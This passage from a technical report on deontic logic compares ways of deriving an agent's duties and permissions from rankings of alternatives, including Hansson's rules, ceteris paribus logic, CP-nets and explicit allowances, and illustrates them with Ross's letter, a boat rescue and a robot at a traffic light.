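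| Rule | Further principle | Is the impossible obligatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximax | Necessitation | no |
| Maximin | Reverse necessitation | yes |
| Interval maximax | A restriction on chains of four actions, each implying the next: if the first and third are obligatory but the second is not, the fourth is obligatory | no |
| Interval maximin | A similar restriction: if the second is obligatory but the first and third are not, the fourth is not | yes |
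| Doubly maximizing | If p implies q and q implies r, and both p and r are obligatory, then q is obligatory | no |
| Weighted | Two conditions on disjunctions | not in general |

The doubly maximizing rule has the simplest of the new principles, which is that an action between two duties in logical strength is itself a duty. This is a much weaker form of necessitation, since the agent needs a duty on each side to infer that the action in between is a duty. Ross's case has a duty on only one side, so the principle doesn't apply.

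The two conditions for the weighted rule show why these theorems are hard to use. Both follow from the arithmetic, but neither is intuitive as a law of duty. The first concerns actions p and q that are forbidden in every form, meaning that no way of doing either is permitted. If "p or r" is forbidden, but "p or s" and "q or r" are not, then "q or s" is not forbidden. Replacing r with s was enough to bring the disjunction above the limit, and so was replacing p with q, so making both replacements cannot bring it back down. The second condition is the mirror image, for actions that are permitted in every form.

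Hansson concludes that maximax, maximin and interval maximin validate clearly implausible principles. The other three do better, but their theorems rely on conditions that he finds too complex and difficult to grasp. In 2002, he thought no one had yet found a plausible semantics as simple as SDL's. His 2004 theorem uses a simpler condition, that "p or q" ranks between p and q, but this constrains the ranking of actions without giving a way to calculate it from the values of alternatives.

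He may judge the doubly maximizing rule too harshly. Its condition, "in every good alternative and missing from some bad one", is only slightly longer than the definition of obligation in SDL and needs no numbers. Its main weakness, which the weighted rule shares, is that it permits keeping the letter when the limit is at "not mail".

### Changing as little as possible

All of Hansson's 2002 rules compare the extremes of two actions even if the extremes differ in many irrelevant ways. The ranking in his 1990 paper instead compares two actions against a fixed background. To compare p and q, Hansson starts from some alternative X and takes three steps:

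1. Change X as little as possible so that the agent does p.
2. Change X as little as possible so that the agent does q.
3. If there are several ways to make these changes, choose pairs that resemble each other as closely as possible, and compare the members of each pair.

If the first member is always at least as good as the second, then p is at least as good as q in X. Whether this holds may depend on the starting point, so there is no single ranking of actions. An action q counts as wrong if, from every starting point, some wrong action is at least as good as q.

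In the letter example, mailing has the value 1, keeping 0 and burning –1. Suppose that not mailing is wrong. Burning is then wrong too, because not mailing is at least as good as burning from every starting point. If we start from the alternative in which the agent burns the letter, "not mailing" requires no change and has the value –1, as does burning, whereas "keeping" requires an unburned letter and has the value 0. Keeping is better than both wrong actions from this starting point, so it is not wrong. "Mail or burn" is therefore not obligatory, and Ross's inference fails. The possibility of a fire no longer matters, because a comparison that starts without a fire doesn't introduce one.

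As with the weighted rule, the inference returns if burning is no worse than keeping. It also returns if we adopt what Hansson calls the association principle, that whatever occurs only together with something wrong is itself wrong. The argument is short:

1. Suppose the agent ought to mail the letter, so that not mailing it is wrong.
2. The agent can keep the letter only if it doesn't mail it.
3. By the association principle, keeping the letter is wrong.
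4. Keeping the letter is the only way to omit "mail or burn", so "mail or burn" is obligatory.

Hansson proves that adding the association principle to his logic gives all of SDL, provided that at least one alternative contains nothing wrong. When the list of alternatives is finite, the principle is equivalent to a form of necessitation that covers practical as well as logical consequences. Someone who wants to escape Ross's paradox must therefore give up the association principle. The principle is attractive in the letter case, because keeping a letter that one ought to mail seems wrong. An agent that rejects the principle can hold that not mailing the letter is wrong but keeping it is not.

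A second drawback is that closeness depends on the sentences used to describe the alternatives. Hansson measures how much of X survives a change by checking which listed sentences remain. Suppose the list contains "the agent mails the letter" and "the agent burns the letter". Starting from mailing, the smallest change that leaves the letter unmailed is to keep it, because "the agent does not burn the letter" stays true. If the second sentence is instead "the agent keeps the letter", the smallest change is to burn it, because "the agent does not keep the letter" stays true. The verdicts about the letter are still the same on both lists, because an action counts as wrong only if it fails the test from every starting point. A rule that used only one starting point could give different verdicts on the two lists.

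### Selected worlds

Osherson and Weinstein (2014), in *Deontic modality based on preference*, take up Hansson's idea of deriving duties from preferences, but they compare actions from a single starting point, the actual situation. They use a selection function from Robert Stalnaker's 1968 analysis of counterfactuals, which picks the closest alternative in which a given sentence is true. A sentence p is obligatory if the closest alternative in which p is true is better than the closest one in which p is false. It is permitted if making it true would not make things worse.

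Their more refined models include every combination of the basic sentences, so we need a fourth alternative in which the agent both mails and burns the letter. Let its value be –½. Suppose the agent has already burned the letter without mailing it:

- The closest alternative with mailing has the value –½, and the actual one has the value –1. Mailing is obligatory.
- The closest alternative with "mail or burn" is the actual one, with the value –1. The closest one without it has the value 0. So "mail or burn" is not obligatory.

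Ross's inference therefore fails. But if the agent is mailing the letter, the same calculation makes "mail or burn" obligatory, because the comparison is between 1 and 0. So the verdict depends on what the agent actually does, a fault much like the one Cariani found in Frank Jackson's account.

When the letter is still on the desk, mailing and burning each change one basic sentence, so either could be the closest way to "mail or burn". Osherson and Weinstein let a designer give the sentences different weights, so that changing a heavier one counts as a larger change. "Mail or burn" is obligatory if burning has the greater weight, because mailing is then closer, but not if mailing has the greater weight, because burning is then closer.

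The weights also affect some seemingly safe inferences. Suppose a government must build a tunnel or a bridge, and it doesn't build a bridge. It seems to follow that it must build a tunnel. Osherson and Weinstein can guarantee this if "bridge" has a greater weight than "tunnel". But the parallel inference, that a government that doesn't build a tunnel must build a bridge, requires the opposite weights, so no set of weights guarantees both.

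The most serious problem is the failure of agglomeration, the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. Osherson and Weinstein defend this failure with the case of someone who ought to spend Saturday morning at the office and ought to spend it with her children. They see no reason to conclude that she ought to do the impossible. But their logic also blocks agglomeration when the agent can do both things. Suppose that each of two drugs would help a patient but the combination would be harmful, and that a care robot has given neither. The closest alternative in which it gives the first drug is better than the actual one, so the robot ought to give it, and the same is true of the second. Giving both is worse than giving neither, so the robot has no duty to give both. A robot that treated its two duties as a task list would give both drugs and harm the patient.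 To avoid this, it would have to recalculate its duties after every action. After giving the first drug, it would then find that it ought not to give the second.

This logic differs from Hansson's in two more ways. First, it has no limit, so any improvement is a duty. If warning the owners would be slightly better than not warning them, the file-clearing agent must warn them. Second, nothing that is certain to be true can be obligatory, because there would be no alternative without it to compare. This excludes the duty to "burn the letter or not burn it", which SDL accepts. However, a version of contranegativity does hold for basic sentences, provided the second omission is strictly worse than the first.

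Osherson and Weinstein also offer a separate argument against Ross's inference. If a duty to do p implied a duty to do p or q, then, given the usual definition of permission, a permission to do two things together would imply a permission to do each. But a medical team may be permitted to anaesthetize a patient and make an incision without being permitted to make the incision whether or not the patient has been anaesthetized. This is a good argument against any logic in which permissions guide single steps, though a defender of SDL can answer that its permissions were never meant to do so.

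### All else being equal

*Modelling Ceteris Paribus Preferences with Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2022) also compares alternatives that differ as little as possible, but requires the comparison to have the same result in every context. "Ceteris paribus" means "all else being equal". In this logic, p is obligatory if p is possible and, for any two alternatives that agree on every basic sentence not mentioned in p, the one where p is true is better than the one where p is false. The definition of permission is similar, but uses "at least as good" instead of "better".

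The four letter alternatives have the same ranking as above, from best to worst: mailing only, neither, both, burning only. To test whether mailing is obligatory, we hold burning fixed and compare mailing with not mailing. Mailing only is better than doing neither, and doing both is better than burning only, so mailing is obligatory. "Mail or burn" contains both basic sentences, so we hold nothing fixed. For it to be obligatory, every alternative in which the agent mails or burns the letter would have to be better than doing neither. Burning only is worse than doing neither, so "mail or burn" is not obligatory.

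This result is more robust than those of the other rules. It doesn't depend on what the agent actually does, and it still holds if burning the letter is exactly as bad as keeping it, because a duty requires a strict improvement. Keeping the letter isn't permitted either, since mailing it would be better. Permission here isn't defined as the absence of a duty to refrain, so keeping the letter can be neither forbidden nor permitted. In this logic, one can therefore reject "mail or burn" without permitting the agent to keep the letter, as long as the agent doesn't treat everything that isn't forbidden as permitted.

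But the original version of the logic depends on wording. "Mail the letter, and either burn it or don't" is logically equivalent to "mail the letter", but because it mentions burning, we no longer hold the burning fixed. We must now compare mailing and burning the letter with doing neither, and doing both is worse. So the agent ought to mail the letter, but it isn't true that it ought to mail the letter and either burn it or not. A program that simplified its rules into an equivalent form could therefore change its duties.

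Loreggia and colleagues acknowledge that this may be a limitation, though they cite a tradition in which a command to do one thing isn't automatically a command to do everything logically equivalent to it. They then remove the problem with a variant that holds fixed the sentences that make no difference to whether p is true, rather than the sentences that p doesn't mention. "Burn it or don't" is true either way, so burning is again held fixed, and either both versions of the duty hold or neither does. Ross's inference still fails, because whether the agent does "mail or burn" depends on both sentences. The variant is clearly better for an agent's specification.

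Another drawback is that a single exceptional context cancels a duty. In the two-drug example, the robot has no duty to give the first drug, because giving it is harmful when the robot has already given the second. It does have a conditional duty to give each drug if it hasn't given the other. This is safer than the result from Osherson and Weinstein's logic. But a general rule can't coexist with a separate exception. "Don't eat with your fingers" requires that eating with your fingers be worse even when the host serves asparagus, which contradicts the duty to eat asparagus with your fingers. The designer must write the exception into the rule, as in the ranked semantics. Until the designer does so, the specification is at least openly inconsistent, instead of implying that there ought to be no asparagus.

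Agglomeration holds only in part. If each of two duties is a basic sentence, the negation of one, or a conjunction of these, and the two duties share no basic sentence, then the agent ought to fulfil both. Compared with an alternative in which it fulfils neither, fulfilling the first makes things better, and fulfilling the second as well makes them better again. Loreggia and colleagues prove this for models that contain every combination of the basic sentences. More complicated duties need not combine in this way.

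*A Ceteris Paribus Deontic Logic* (Loreggia, Lorini and Sartor, 2020), which presents an earlier version of the logic, did not require an obligatory action to be possible. No alternative contains a contradiction, so there was nothing to compare, and impossible actions were trivially obligatory. The 2022 definition excludes them but still makes tautologies obligatory. Loreggia and colleagues point out that also requiring the omission to be possible would exclude tautologies.

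### CP-nets

A practical advantage of the ceteris paribus logic is its connection to conditional preference networks (CP-nets), a compact format that AI researchers already use to store preferences. In a CP-net, each basic sentence has a table that gives its preferred value, true or false, all else being equal. If that preference depends on other sentences, arrows connect them to this one, and the table has one row for each combination of their values.

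Loreggia and colleagues illustrate this with a mayor who regulates beach houses. Under the mayor's rules, there should be no dogs, there should be a fence if there is a dog and no fence if there isn't, and cats are allowed without restriction. Three basic sentences give eight alternatives, but the network needs only three tables. The table for cats ranks having a cat and not having one equally, and the table for dogs ranks no dog above a dog. The table for fences has two rows, because the preference depends on whether there is a dog. To find the alternatives that satisfy all the rules, a program sets "dog" to false, then "fence" to false, and leaves "cat" open. If there is a dog anyway, the other row of the table for fences gives the contrary-to-duty obligation to have a fence.

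The savings grow quickly because each additional sentence doubles the number of alternatives. Loreggia and colleagues also prove that a program can check in polynomial time whether duties and permissions are jointly satisfiable, if they concern ordinary facts and not other duties. The result assumes a fixed, finite list of basic sentences, so checking may not stay easy as the list grows.

The correspondence with CP-nets covers only part of the logic. Each duty or permission must concern a single basic sentence or its negation, and its condition must be a conjunction of such sentences. This format allows "back up the files" and "if you have made no backup, warn the owners", but it excludes "mail the letter or burn it" and "feed one child or the other", a duty that a parent with too little food would need. A designer who writes duties directly as a CP-net avoids Ross's paradox because the format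 cannot express a disjunctive duty.

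## Must an agent do the harm that its duty involves?

In Hansson's boat case, an agent ought to take a boat without its owner's consent and use it to rescue a drowning person. If nothing else can reach the person in time, every agent that fulfils this duty takes the boat, whatever logic its designers chose. The logic determines only whether taking the boat is a separate duty. Hansson thinks it isn't, since nobody has an obligation to take the boat "in isolation". The distinction matters when an agent stores its duties as a list, because it may act on one duty and neglect the others.

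### One boat

Hansson gives no numbers for the case, so the values and calculations in this section are this report's own. Suppose the agent has three alternatives. Taking the boat and rescuing the swimmer is worth 10, doing neither is worth 0, and taking the boat without rescuing anyone is worth –2. Under the weighted rule with δ = ½, the value of an action is the average of the values of its best and worst alternatives. Let the limit be –1.

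| Action | Best | Worst | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the boat and rescue | 10 | 10 | 10 | obligatory |
| Take the boat | 10 | –2 | 4 | permitted, not obligatory |
| Leave the boat | 0 | 0 | 0 | permitted |
| Omit "take the boat and rescue" | 0 | –2 | –1 | forbidden |
| Take the boat without rescuing | –2 | –2 | –2 | forbidden |

"Take the boat and rescue" is obligatory because omitting it has the value –1, which is at the limit. "Take the boat" is not obligatory because omitting it has the value 0, which is above the limit. So necessitation fails, as Hansson wants.

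The drawback is in the third row. The agent is permitted to leave the boat, but it rescues nobody in the only alternative where it does so. It therefore cannot use the permission without violating its duty.

Adjusting the limit doesn't help. The table stays the same for any limit that is at least –1 and less than 0. With a limit below –1, the agent has no duty to rescue anyone. With a limit of 0, leaving the boat is forbidden, so taking it becomes a duty.

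### Why some permissions are useless

Hansson's 1990 paper explains why this happens. The exact association principle is that p is wrong if every alternative in which the agent does p also contains some wrong action, which may differ from one alternative to the next. Leaving the boat meets this condition, since the agent then always fails to rescue the swimmer. But leaving the boat isn't wrong under the weighted rule, so the rule violates the principle.

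Theorem T4 lists what follows for duties when the principle holds:

1. If the agent does q in every alternative in which it does p, then Op implies Oq.
2. If p logically implies q, then Op implies Oq.
3. O(p ∧ q) implies both Op and Oq.
4. Op implies O(p ∨ q).
5. O(p ∨ ¬p) is true.

The second is necessitation, and the fourth is Ross's inference. Hansson notes that philosophers doubted the third before modern deontic logic existed, and cites Karl Menger's 1934 work.

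The first consequence is the strongest because it covers practical as well as logical implications. A designer can't avoid the problem by writing the duty as "rescue the swimmer", without mentioning a boat. The agent takes the boat in every alternative that includes a rescue, so under the association principle it still has a duty to take the boat.

Theorem T5 states that if the list of alternatives is finite, the first consequence is equivalent to the association principle. One direction follows from T4:

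1. Suppose Op, and suppose the agent does q whenever it does p.
2. Then whenever it omits q, it also omits p, which is wrong.
3. By the association principle, omitting q is wrong, so Oq.

The other direction uses agglomeration:

1. Suppose every alternative in which the agent does p contains something wrong. Choose one wrong action from each of these alternatives.
2. The agent ought to avoid each of the chosen actions, so by agglomeration it ought to avoid them all. In other words, doing at least one of them is wrong.
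3. Whenever the agent does p, it does at least one of them. By the first consequence in T4, p is wrong.

With infinitely many alternatives, the second step could require an infinitely long sentence. Hansson proved the theorem for his 1990 system, but the argument works for the weighted rule because that rule also validates agglomeration.

The first of these proofs shows why a better ranking can't remove the useless permission. Suppose necessitation fails, so that p is obligatory and implies q, but q is not obligatory. The agent is then permitted to omit q, but it can't do so without also omitting p, which is wrong. So if "permitted" means that there is no duty to refrain, every logic that drops necessitation has some permission that the agent can't use without doing wrong. The second proof shows that keeping necessitation avoids this problem, because every permitted action then occurs in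 at least one alternative that contains nothing wrong.

Defining permission separately, as Loreggia and colleagues do, makes the problem worse here because it gives the agent conflicting obligations. Their logic compares alternatives that are otherwise alike. The agent can't rescue anyone without the boat, so taking the boat can be compared with leaving it only when the agent rescues nobody. In that case leaving it is better, so by their definition the agent ought to leave the boat. But the agent also ought to take the boat and rescue the swimmer, because that alternative is better than both of the others.

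### Two boats

Now suppose that the agent also has its own boat, and that a rescue with it is worth 11. This is the best alternative, so in SDL the agent ought to use its own boat and is forbidden to take the other one. The weighted rule with the same limit gives different results:

- Rescuing the swimmer is still obligatory, because omitting it has the value –1.
- Taking the other boat has the value 4, so it is permitted.
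- Not using its own boat also has the value 4, so the agent may leave its own boat ashore.

The agent must rescue the swimmer but may use either boat. It is tempting to credit this freedom to the failure of necessitation, but it comes from the limit. To see this, consider an all-worlds semantics that counts every alternative worth at least 10 as ideal:

| Semantics | Taking the other boat when it is the only one | Taking it when the agent has its own |
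|---|---|---|
| SDL, only the best alternative is ideal | obligatory | forbidden |
| All-worlds, anything worth at least 10 is ideal | obligatory | optional |
| Weighted rule, limit –1 | optional | optional |

All three rows use the same ranking of alternatives, which determines only that a rescue with the agent's own boat is slightly better. The first and second rows differ in whether the second-best alternative counts as good enough. The second and third differ in the one-boat case because only the all-worlds semantics validates necessitation.

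SDL with a single best alternative is perfectionist. Hansson proves that perfectionism implies the association principle, and that perfectionism and the existence of at least one best alternative together yield all of SDL. But necessitation doesn't require perfectionism, as the second row shows. Hansson makes a similar observation in a footnote to his chapter in Gabbay, Horty and colleagues' *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*.

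Perfectionism gives the better answer about the two boats. Someone who takes a stranger's boat when his own is next to it does a wrong he could easily have avoided, and the lower limit permits this. However, SDL would give the same answer if the one-point difference came from something trivial, such as which boat has the more comfortable seat. The ranking shows that one rescue is better, but not that it is better because it avoids wronging someone.

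Raising the limit in the weighted rule is a poor remedy. A limit of 4 forbids taking the other boat but still permits "take the other boat and rescue", which has the value 10, even though it includes the forbidden action. Forbidding that too requires a limit of 10, which creates the same conflict as in the stolen-car case, because "take the other boat or don't" has the value 4.5.

A designer can instead evaluate the choice in two steps, first establishing that the agent must rescue the swimmer and then comparing only the two rescues. In the second step, a limit of 10 forbids taking the other boat and creates no conflict. But the limit has to change with the available options. If the agent's own boat has a hole in it, the only remaining rescue is worth 10, and the same limit would forbid it.

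### Professor Procrastinate

An agent might do the harmful part of its duty and then not do the rest. In the boat case, this is the alternative worth –2. *Oughts, options, and actualism* (Jackson and Pargetter, 1986) gives the best-known example. Professor Procrastinate is invited to review a book that he is the person best qualified to review. It would be best if he accepted and wrote the review. But if he accepted, he wouldn't write it, which would be worse than declining and leaving the job to someone less qualified.

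The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) describes the wider dispute over how an agent's duties depend on what it would freely do. Possibilists hold that Procrastinate ought to accept, since he can accept and write. Jackson and Pargetter are actualists, who evaluate an option by what the agent would do if he took it. On their view, Procrastinate ought to decline, but he also ought to accept and write, because that combination is his best option.

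Procrastinate can't decline and also accept and write. Jackson and Pargetter reply, in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he did accept and write, it would be false that he wouldn't write after accepting, so he would have had no duty to decline. This may satisfy a critic judging Procrastinate afterwards, but it doesn't help an agent that looks up its duties before it acts. The agent would find a duty to decline and a duty to accept and write, and by agglomeration it would have a duty to do both, which is impossible.

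The weighted rule avoids this conflict. If accepting and writing is worth 10, declining 0, and accepting without writing –2, the calculation is the same as for the single boat. Procrastinate ought to accept and write but has no separate duty to accept. The rule permits declining but never makes it a duty.

Dropping necessitation also gives better results when the agent fails to do its whole duty. The table shows which duties the agent violates in the one-boat case, leaving tautologies aside:

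| What the agent does | Violated in SDL | Violated under the weighted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the boat and rescues | none | none |
| Does neither | "take and rescue"; "take" | "take and rescue" |
| Takes the boat without rescuing | "take and rescue"; "if you take, rescue" | "take and rescue"; "if you take, rescue" |

As with Ross's letter, an agent that counted its violations in SDL would be indifferent between the two failures, leaving the boat alone and taking it for nothing. Under the weighted rule, leaving it alone violates one fewer duty than taking it for nothing. This difference is the strongest practical argument for giving up necessitation here.

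Linguistic evidence, however, suggests that an agent who has to do two things has to do each of them. Blumberg and Hawthorne observe in *Inheritance* that "Procrastinate has to accept and write, but he doesn't have to accept" sounds unacceptable, much like von Fintel's example about wine and alcohol.

Blumberg and Hawthorne explain the puzzle by distinguishing two lists of options. The short list contains only accepting and declining. The long list splits accepting into two options: accepting and writing, and accepting without writing. We tend to judge "he ought to accept" by the short list, because advice usually concerns what someone can do immediately. "He ought to accept and write" requires the long list, since the short one doesn't settle whether he writes. Necessitation holds within each list, and only seems to fail because we switch lists. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute*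 (2009) points out that Jackson and Pargetter had also separated evaluating options from choosing which options to evaluate.

To use the short list, we need a single value for accepting, and Blumberg and Hawthorne suggest expected value. In the boat case, let c be the probability that the agent completes the rescue after taking the boat. The expected value of taking it is 10c – 2(1 – c), or 12c – 2, which is above 0 when c is greater than 1/6. A reasonably reliable agent therefore ought to take the boat on either list. If taking the boat without completing the rescue were worth –100, c would have to be greater than 10/11. This fits Blumberg and Hawthorne's judgment that "he ought to accept" is false in a variant where Procrastinate will quite likely write the review, but accepting without writing it would be catastrophic.

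Hansson rejects such probabilities in deliberation. In his example from the handbook edited by Gabbay and colleagues, you are deciding whether to keep some extra income or give it to charity. If the probability that you will keep it influenced your decision, you wouldn't be treating both options as open. This is a good objection to an agent that cites its own laziness as a reason to decline, but not to one that allows for a rough sea or an unreliable engine.

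It also raises a question about Hansson's bank janitor, who will probably steal the money he ought to deliver. The weighted rule does not use that probability, so it gives an honest janitor the same duties as this one, as long as theft is on the list.

The list of alternatives also affects the duty to rescue. Suppose the designers make the agent so dependable that it can no longer take the boat without completing the rescue. Only the alternatives worth 10 and 0 remain, so omitting the rescue now has the value 0. Because this is above the limit of –1, the duty to rescue disappears, and the designers would have to raise the limit to 0 to restore it. But a duty to save someone's life shouldn't depend on whether the agent could also take the boat without completing the rescue.

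### Choosing among whole alternatives

An agent can avoid useless permissions by first discarding every alternative in which it does something forbidden and then choosing among the rest, never acting on a single permission alone. Only the rescue remains when there is one boat, and both rescues remain when there are two boats and a limit of –1.

Whole alternatives are a safer basis for choice because only preferences between complete alternatives are stable, with no details left to add that could reverse them. In Hansson's example, a man prefers tea to coffee, but prefers coffee with a sweet dessert, unless he had tea with the main course, in which case he prefers tea with the dessert too. Similarly, leaving the boat seems acceptable until we add that the agent rescues nobody.

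This remedy also makes the dispute about necessitation matter less. The remaining alternatives form a selected set, as in SDL, and the agent does whatever they all have in common. Necessitation then affects only how the agent compares its failures and what it reports as done.

A plan is useful only if the agent will carry it out. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, call a course of action securable if the agent can now form an intention that would lead it to complete the course. If Procrastinate can form no intention now that would lead him to write the review, we remove "accept and write" from his alternatives. Declining is then worth 0 and accepting –2, so he ought to decline, both in SDL and under the weighted rule with a limit of –1.

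Securability would also help with another of Hansson's examples, an alcoholic who has driven drunk. He plausibly ought to have an alcohol lock installed in his car, but in his best option he never gets drunk again, so under SDL he has no reason to install one. If staying sober isn't securable for him, the best course that is securable may well include the lock. The test for securability must be strict, however, because an agent that treated unwillingness as inability could excuse itself from any demanding duty.

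### Marking some duties as means

Another remedy keeps necessitation but labels each derived duty with the duty it serves. "Take the boat" would carry the label "for the rescue". The agent may count a labelled duty as fulfilled only when it has fulfilled the original one, so an agent that took the boat and went fishing would not have fulfilled its duty to take the boat. The labelled duty lapses if the swimmer reaches the shore unaided. The same method works for Ross's letter, because burning the letter doesn't fulfil the duty to mail it.

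The labels express a distinction that many critics of necessitation have drawn. Geoffrey Sayre-McCord, whom Hansson quotes, pointed out in 1986 that we can't avoid bringing about the necessary consequences of our actions, but that doesn't mean we're obligated to bring them about. But a label isn't part of the formula O(take), so a program must store how it derived each duty and update the labels when one action serves several duties.

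Labels also don't rule out harmful ways of fulfilling the original duty. Bengt Hansson, who defended necessitation in 1969, gave the example of a duty to help a disabled man downstairs, which one could fulfil, in a sense, by kicking him down the stairs. The duty is logically equivalent to a duty to help him either by kicking him or without kicking him, and nobody who accepts the duty approves of both. Since "help him downstairs" is the original duty, it has no warning label, so the agent still has to check the whole course of action.

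### Keeping necessitation and making amends

The last remedy is to accept that the agent ought to take the boat and to record the harm as a reason for redress. The owner has lost the use of the boat and perhaps some fuel, and a good rescuer would apologize and pay. In SDL, we can't record the harm by also calling the taking forbidden, because O(take) and F(take) contradict each other.

In his chapter in the handbook by Gabbay and colleagues, Hansson suggests using two "oughts" of different strength. Suppose a man has promised his wife never to leave her and his mistress that he will marry her. Under a strict "ought", he ought to keep both promises, which may help to determine what reparation he owes. To decide what to do now, he needs a weaker "ought" that doesn't require the impossible.

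Two limits on the same ranking aren't enough for the boat case. The best and worst alternatives both include taking the boat, so "take the boat" and "take the boat or leave it" both have the value 4, and any limit that forbids the first also forbids the second. The designer needs a separate ranking, based only on the owner's interests, that places leaving the boat above taking it. The agent then chooses its course of action by the first ranking and treats each violation under the second as a debt.

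The duty to repay the debt is a conditional obligation, O(compensate/take), and whether it holds depends on what the alternatives describe. Hansson reports a 1977 example by Holly Goldman in which someone returns a borrowed book almost two years late. In the best worlds where he returns it that late, the owner has released him from his promise, so he has no duty to apologize. Similarly, if the alternatives are whole worlds, the owner of the boat consents in the best worlds where the agent takes it, and the agent owes him nothing. Restricting the alternatives to the agent's own actions prevents this, because the lack of consent is then a fixed fact.

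A duty to compensate also needs a higher limit than a duty to rescue. Suppose a rescue with the borrowed boat is worth 10 if the agent compensates the owner and 9 if it doesn't. The best alternative includes compensation, so compensation is a duty in SDL. Under the weighted rule, omitting compensation has the value ½(9) + ½(–2) = 3.5, far above the limit of –1, so the agent need not compensate the owner. A limit low enough to prohibit only the failure to save a life will permit the agent to leave most smaller debts unpaid.

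## When can an agent safely act on a permission?

In SDL and in the ranked semantics, a permission means only that at least one of the best alternatives includes the action, so an agent that acts on it can still do wrong. For example, the file-clearing agent is permitted to warn the owners, but it does wrong if it warns them and skips the backup.

### Weak and strong permission

Logicians call this kind of permission weak. An action is strongly permitted if every alternative that includes it is acceptable. The agent has a strong permission to make a backup, since both alternatives with a backup are ideal. It has only a weak permission to warn the owners, because one alternative with a warning is not ideal.

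A weak permission extends to any less specific action, which creates a version of Ross's paradox for permissions. *Agentive Permissions in Multiagent Systems* (Shi, 2024) gives the example of a child who may eat an apple and therefore may also "eat an apple or drink alcohol". A strong permission instead extends to any more specific action. If every way of making a backup is acceptable, so is making one at night or without warning anybody.

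An agent can therefore act on a strong permission without checking what else it is doing. But strong permissions are rare. If the list of alternatives also includes one in which the agent makes a backup and then wipes the disk, making a backup is no longer strongly permitted, although "make a backup and leave the disk alone" may still be. As the list grows, only very detailed descriptions of conduct remain strongly permitted.

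In legal theory, "strong permission" also has an older meaning, which is a permission someone has explicitly granted rather than the mere absence of a prohibition. *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic* (Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues, 2012) studies explicit permissions that work as exceptions to opposite obligations, like a rule that cottages by the sea may have a fence. Such permissions have been slow to appear in ranked semantics, and *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)* (2026) still lists them as future work. From here on, "strong" means that every way of doing the action is acceptable, and "explicit" means that someone has granted the permission.

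### Tea or coffee

A host who tells a guest "you may have tea or coffee" normally means that the guest may have tea and may have coffee. Deontic logicians call the inference from "p or q is permitted" to "p is permitted and q is permitted" free choice. It is valid for strong permission, because if every alternative with tea or coffee is acceptable, so is every alternative with tea and every alternative with coffee. But it is invalid for weak permission, because the best alternatives might all include tea while none include coffee.

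Adding free choice to a logic of weak permission has disastrous results:

1. Suppose the guest may have tea.
2. Weak permission extends to anything less specific, so the guest may have tea or set fire to the house.
3. By free choice, the guest may set fire to the house.

Even if the second step is blocked, free choice still permits the guest to have tea and start a fire, because "have tea" is logically equivalent to "have tea and start a fire, or have tea and start no fire". Free choice also expands duties. Suppose the guest ought to have tea but has no duty to have tea and start a fire. Then the guest may omit the tea or omit the fire. By free choice, the guest may omit the tea, which contradicts the duty to have tea. So a duty to have tea implies a duty to have tea and start a fire.

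Some logicians restrict the free choice inference. *A logic for default deontic reasoning* considers someone who may "work or relax or not pay the bill" but also ought to pay the bill. Unrestricted free choice would permit this person not to pay, so the logic uses a guarded version of the rule. In a keynote abstract in the volume edited by Maranhão and colleagues, Huimin Dong instead proposes adding a notion of normality to the semantics of permission. On this kind of view, we can read "you may have tea" as covering the normal ways of having tea but not those that involve arson.

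### A designer's list of allowances

Strong permission covers too little and weak permission too much. In *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators*, Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues (2025) suggest starting from what a designer has allowed. They ask what an agent may do if it may act only on permissions the designer has stated or that follow from the stated ones.

The designer writes a finite list of sentences, the permission base. Each sentence on the list is an explicit allowance. A conditional allowance such as "the robot may cross on green" takes the form of a material conditional, "if the light is green, the robot crosses". The list then determines a ranking of states, which play the part of alternatives:

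- One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every allowance that the other satisfies.
- It is better if it also satisfies at least one more.
- If each satisfies an allowance that the other does not, neither is better.

Since the list is finite, there is no endless sequence of better and better states, so there is always a best state among those that meet a possible condition. Implicit permission is then the conditional permission P(q/p) of the ranked semantics, applied to this ranking. Without the explicit allowances, the logic is Åqvist's system F with cautious monotony.

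Explicit allowances are purely syntactic: a sentence is explicitly allowed only if it is on the list, so an allowance for p isn't an allowance for "p or p". This helps with free choice. A designer can adopt the policy that whenever "tea or coffee" is on the list, "tea" and "coffee" are on it too. Listing "tea" doesn't put "tea or arson" on the list, so the policy doesn't then add "arson". Ciabattoni and colleagues give a model in which a policy of this kind holds and none of the unwanted results follows.

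### The robot at the traffic light

Their main example is a mobile robot with two explicit allowances:

- Green rule: the robot may cross when the light is green.
- Clear-road rule: the robot may cross when the light is green or flashing orange and no vehicle is approaching from the right.

The light is always exactly one of red, green or flashing orange, and the robot is able to cross on green when no vehicle is coming. The question is whether permission to cross follows from these assumptions:

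| Result | What the robot knows | Does permission to cross follow? |
|---|---|---|
| (9) | The light is red | no |
| (10) | The light is green | yes |
| (11) | The light is flashing orange | no |
| (12) | The light is not red and no vehicle is coming from the right | yes |

Result (10) holds because a state in which the robot crosses on green satisfies the green rule, and so does every better state. Some best green state therefore satisfies the rule, and a green state can satisfy it only if the robot crosses. Result (12) follows from the clear-road rule in the same way, since a light that isn't red must be green or orange. On orange alone, the robot doesn't know whether a vehicle is coming, so the clear-road rule doesn't determine whether it may cross. Neither rule covers a red light.

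The two negative results do not mean that crossing is prohibited. An action is defeasibly prohibited if the assumptions imply permission to omit it but not permission to do it, and defeasibly obligatory if omitting it is defeasibly prohibited. These verdicts are defeasible because a further allowance can cancel them. Any action that isn't defeasibly prohibited is tacitly permitted. Crossing on red is therefore tacitly permitted, because the designer has not allowed the robot to wait at a red light. Ciabattoni and colleagues warn that an agent should not act on a tacit permission alone.

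Result (9) also depends on a point that a programmer could easily miss. A conditional is true whenever its second half is true, so every state in which the robot crosses satisfies both rules, even if the light is red. If the two rules are the entire list, no state is better than one with a crossing, and crossing on red is implicitly permitted as long as it is possible. The only reason this permission doesn't follow from the two rules is that it would have to hold for every list that includes them, and a longer list might also contain "the robot may wait on red". Software that checked only a single model built from the designer's list would send the robot through the red light.

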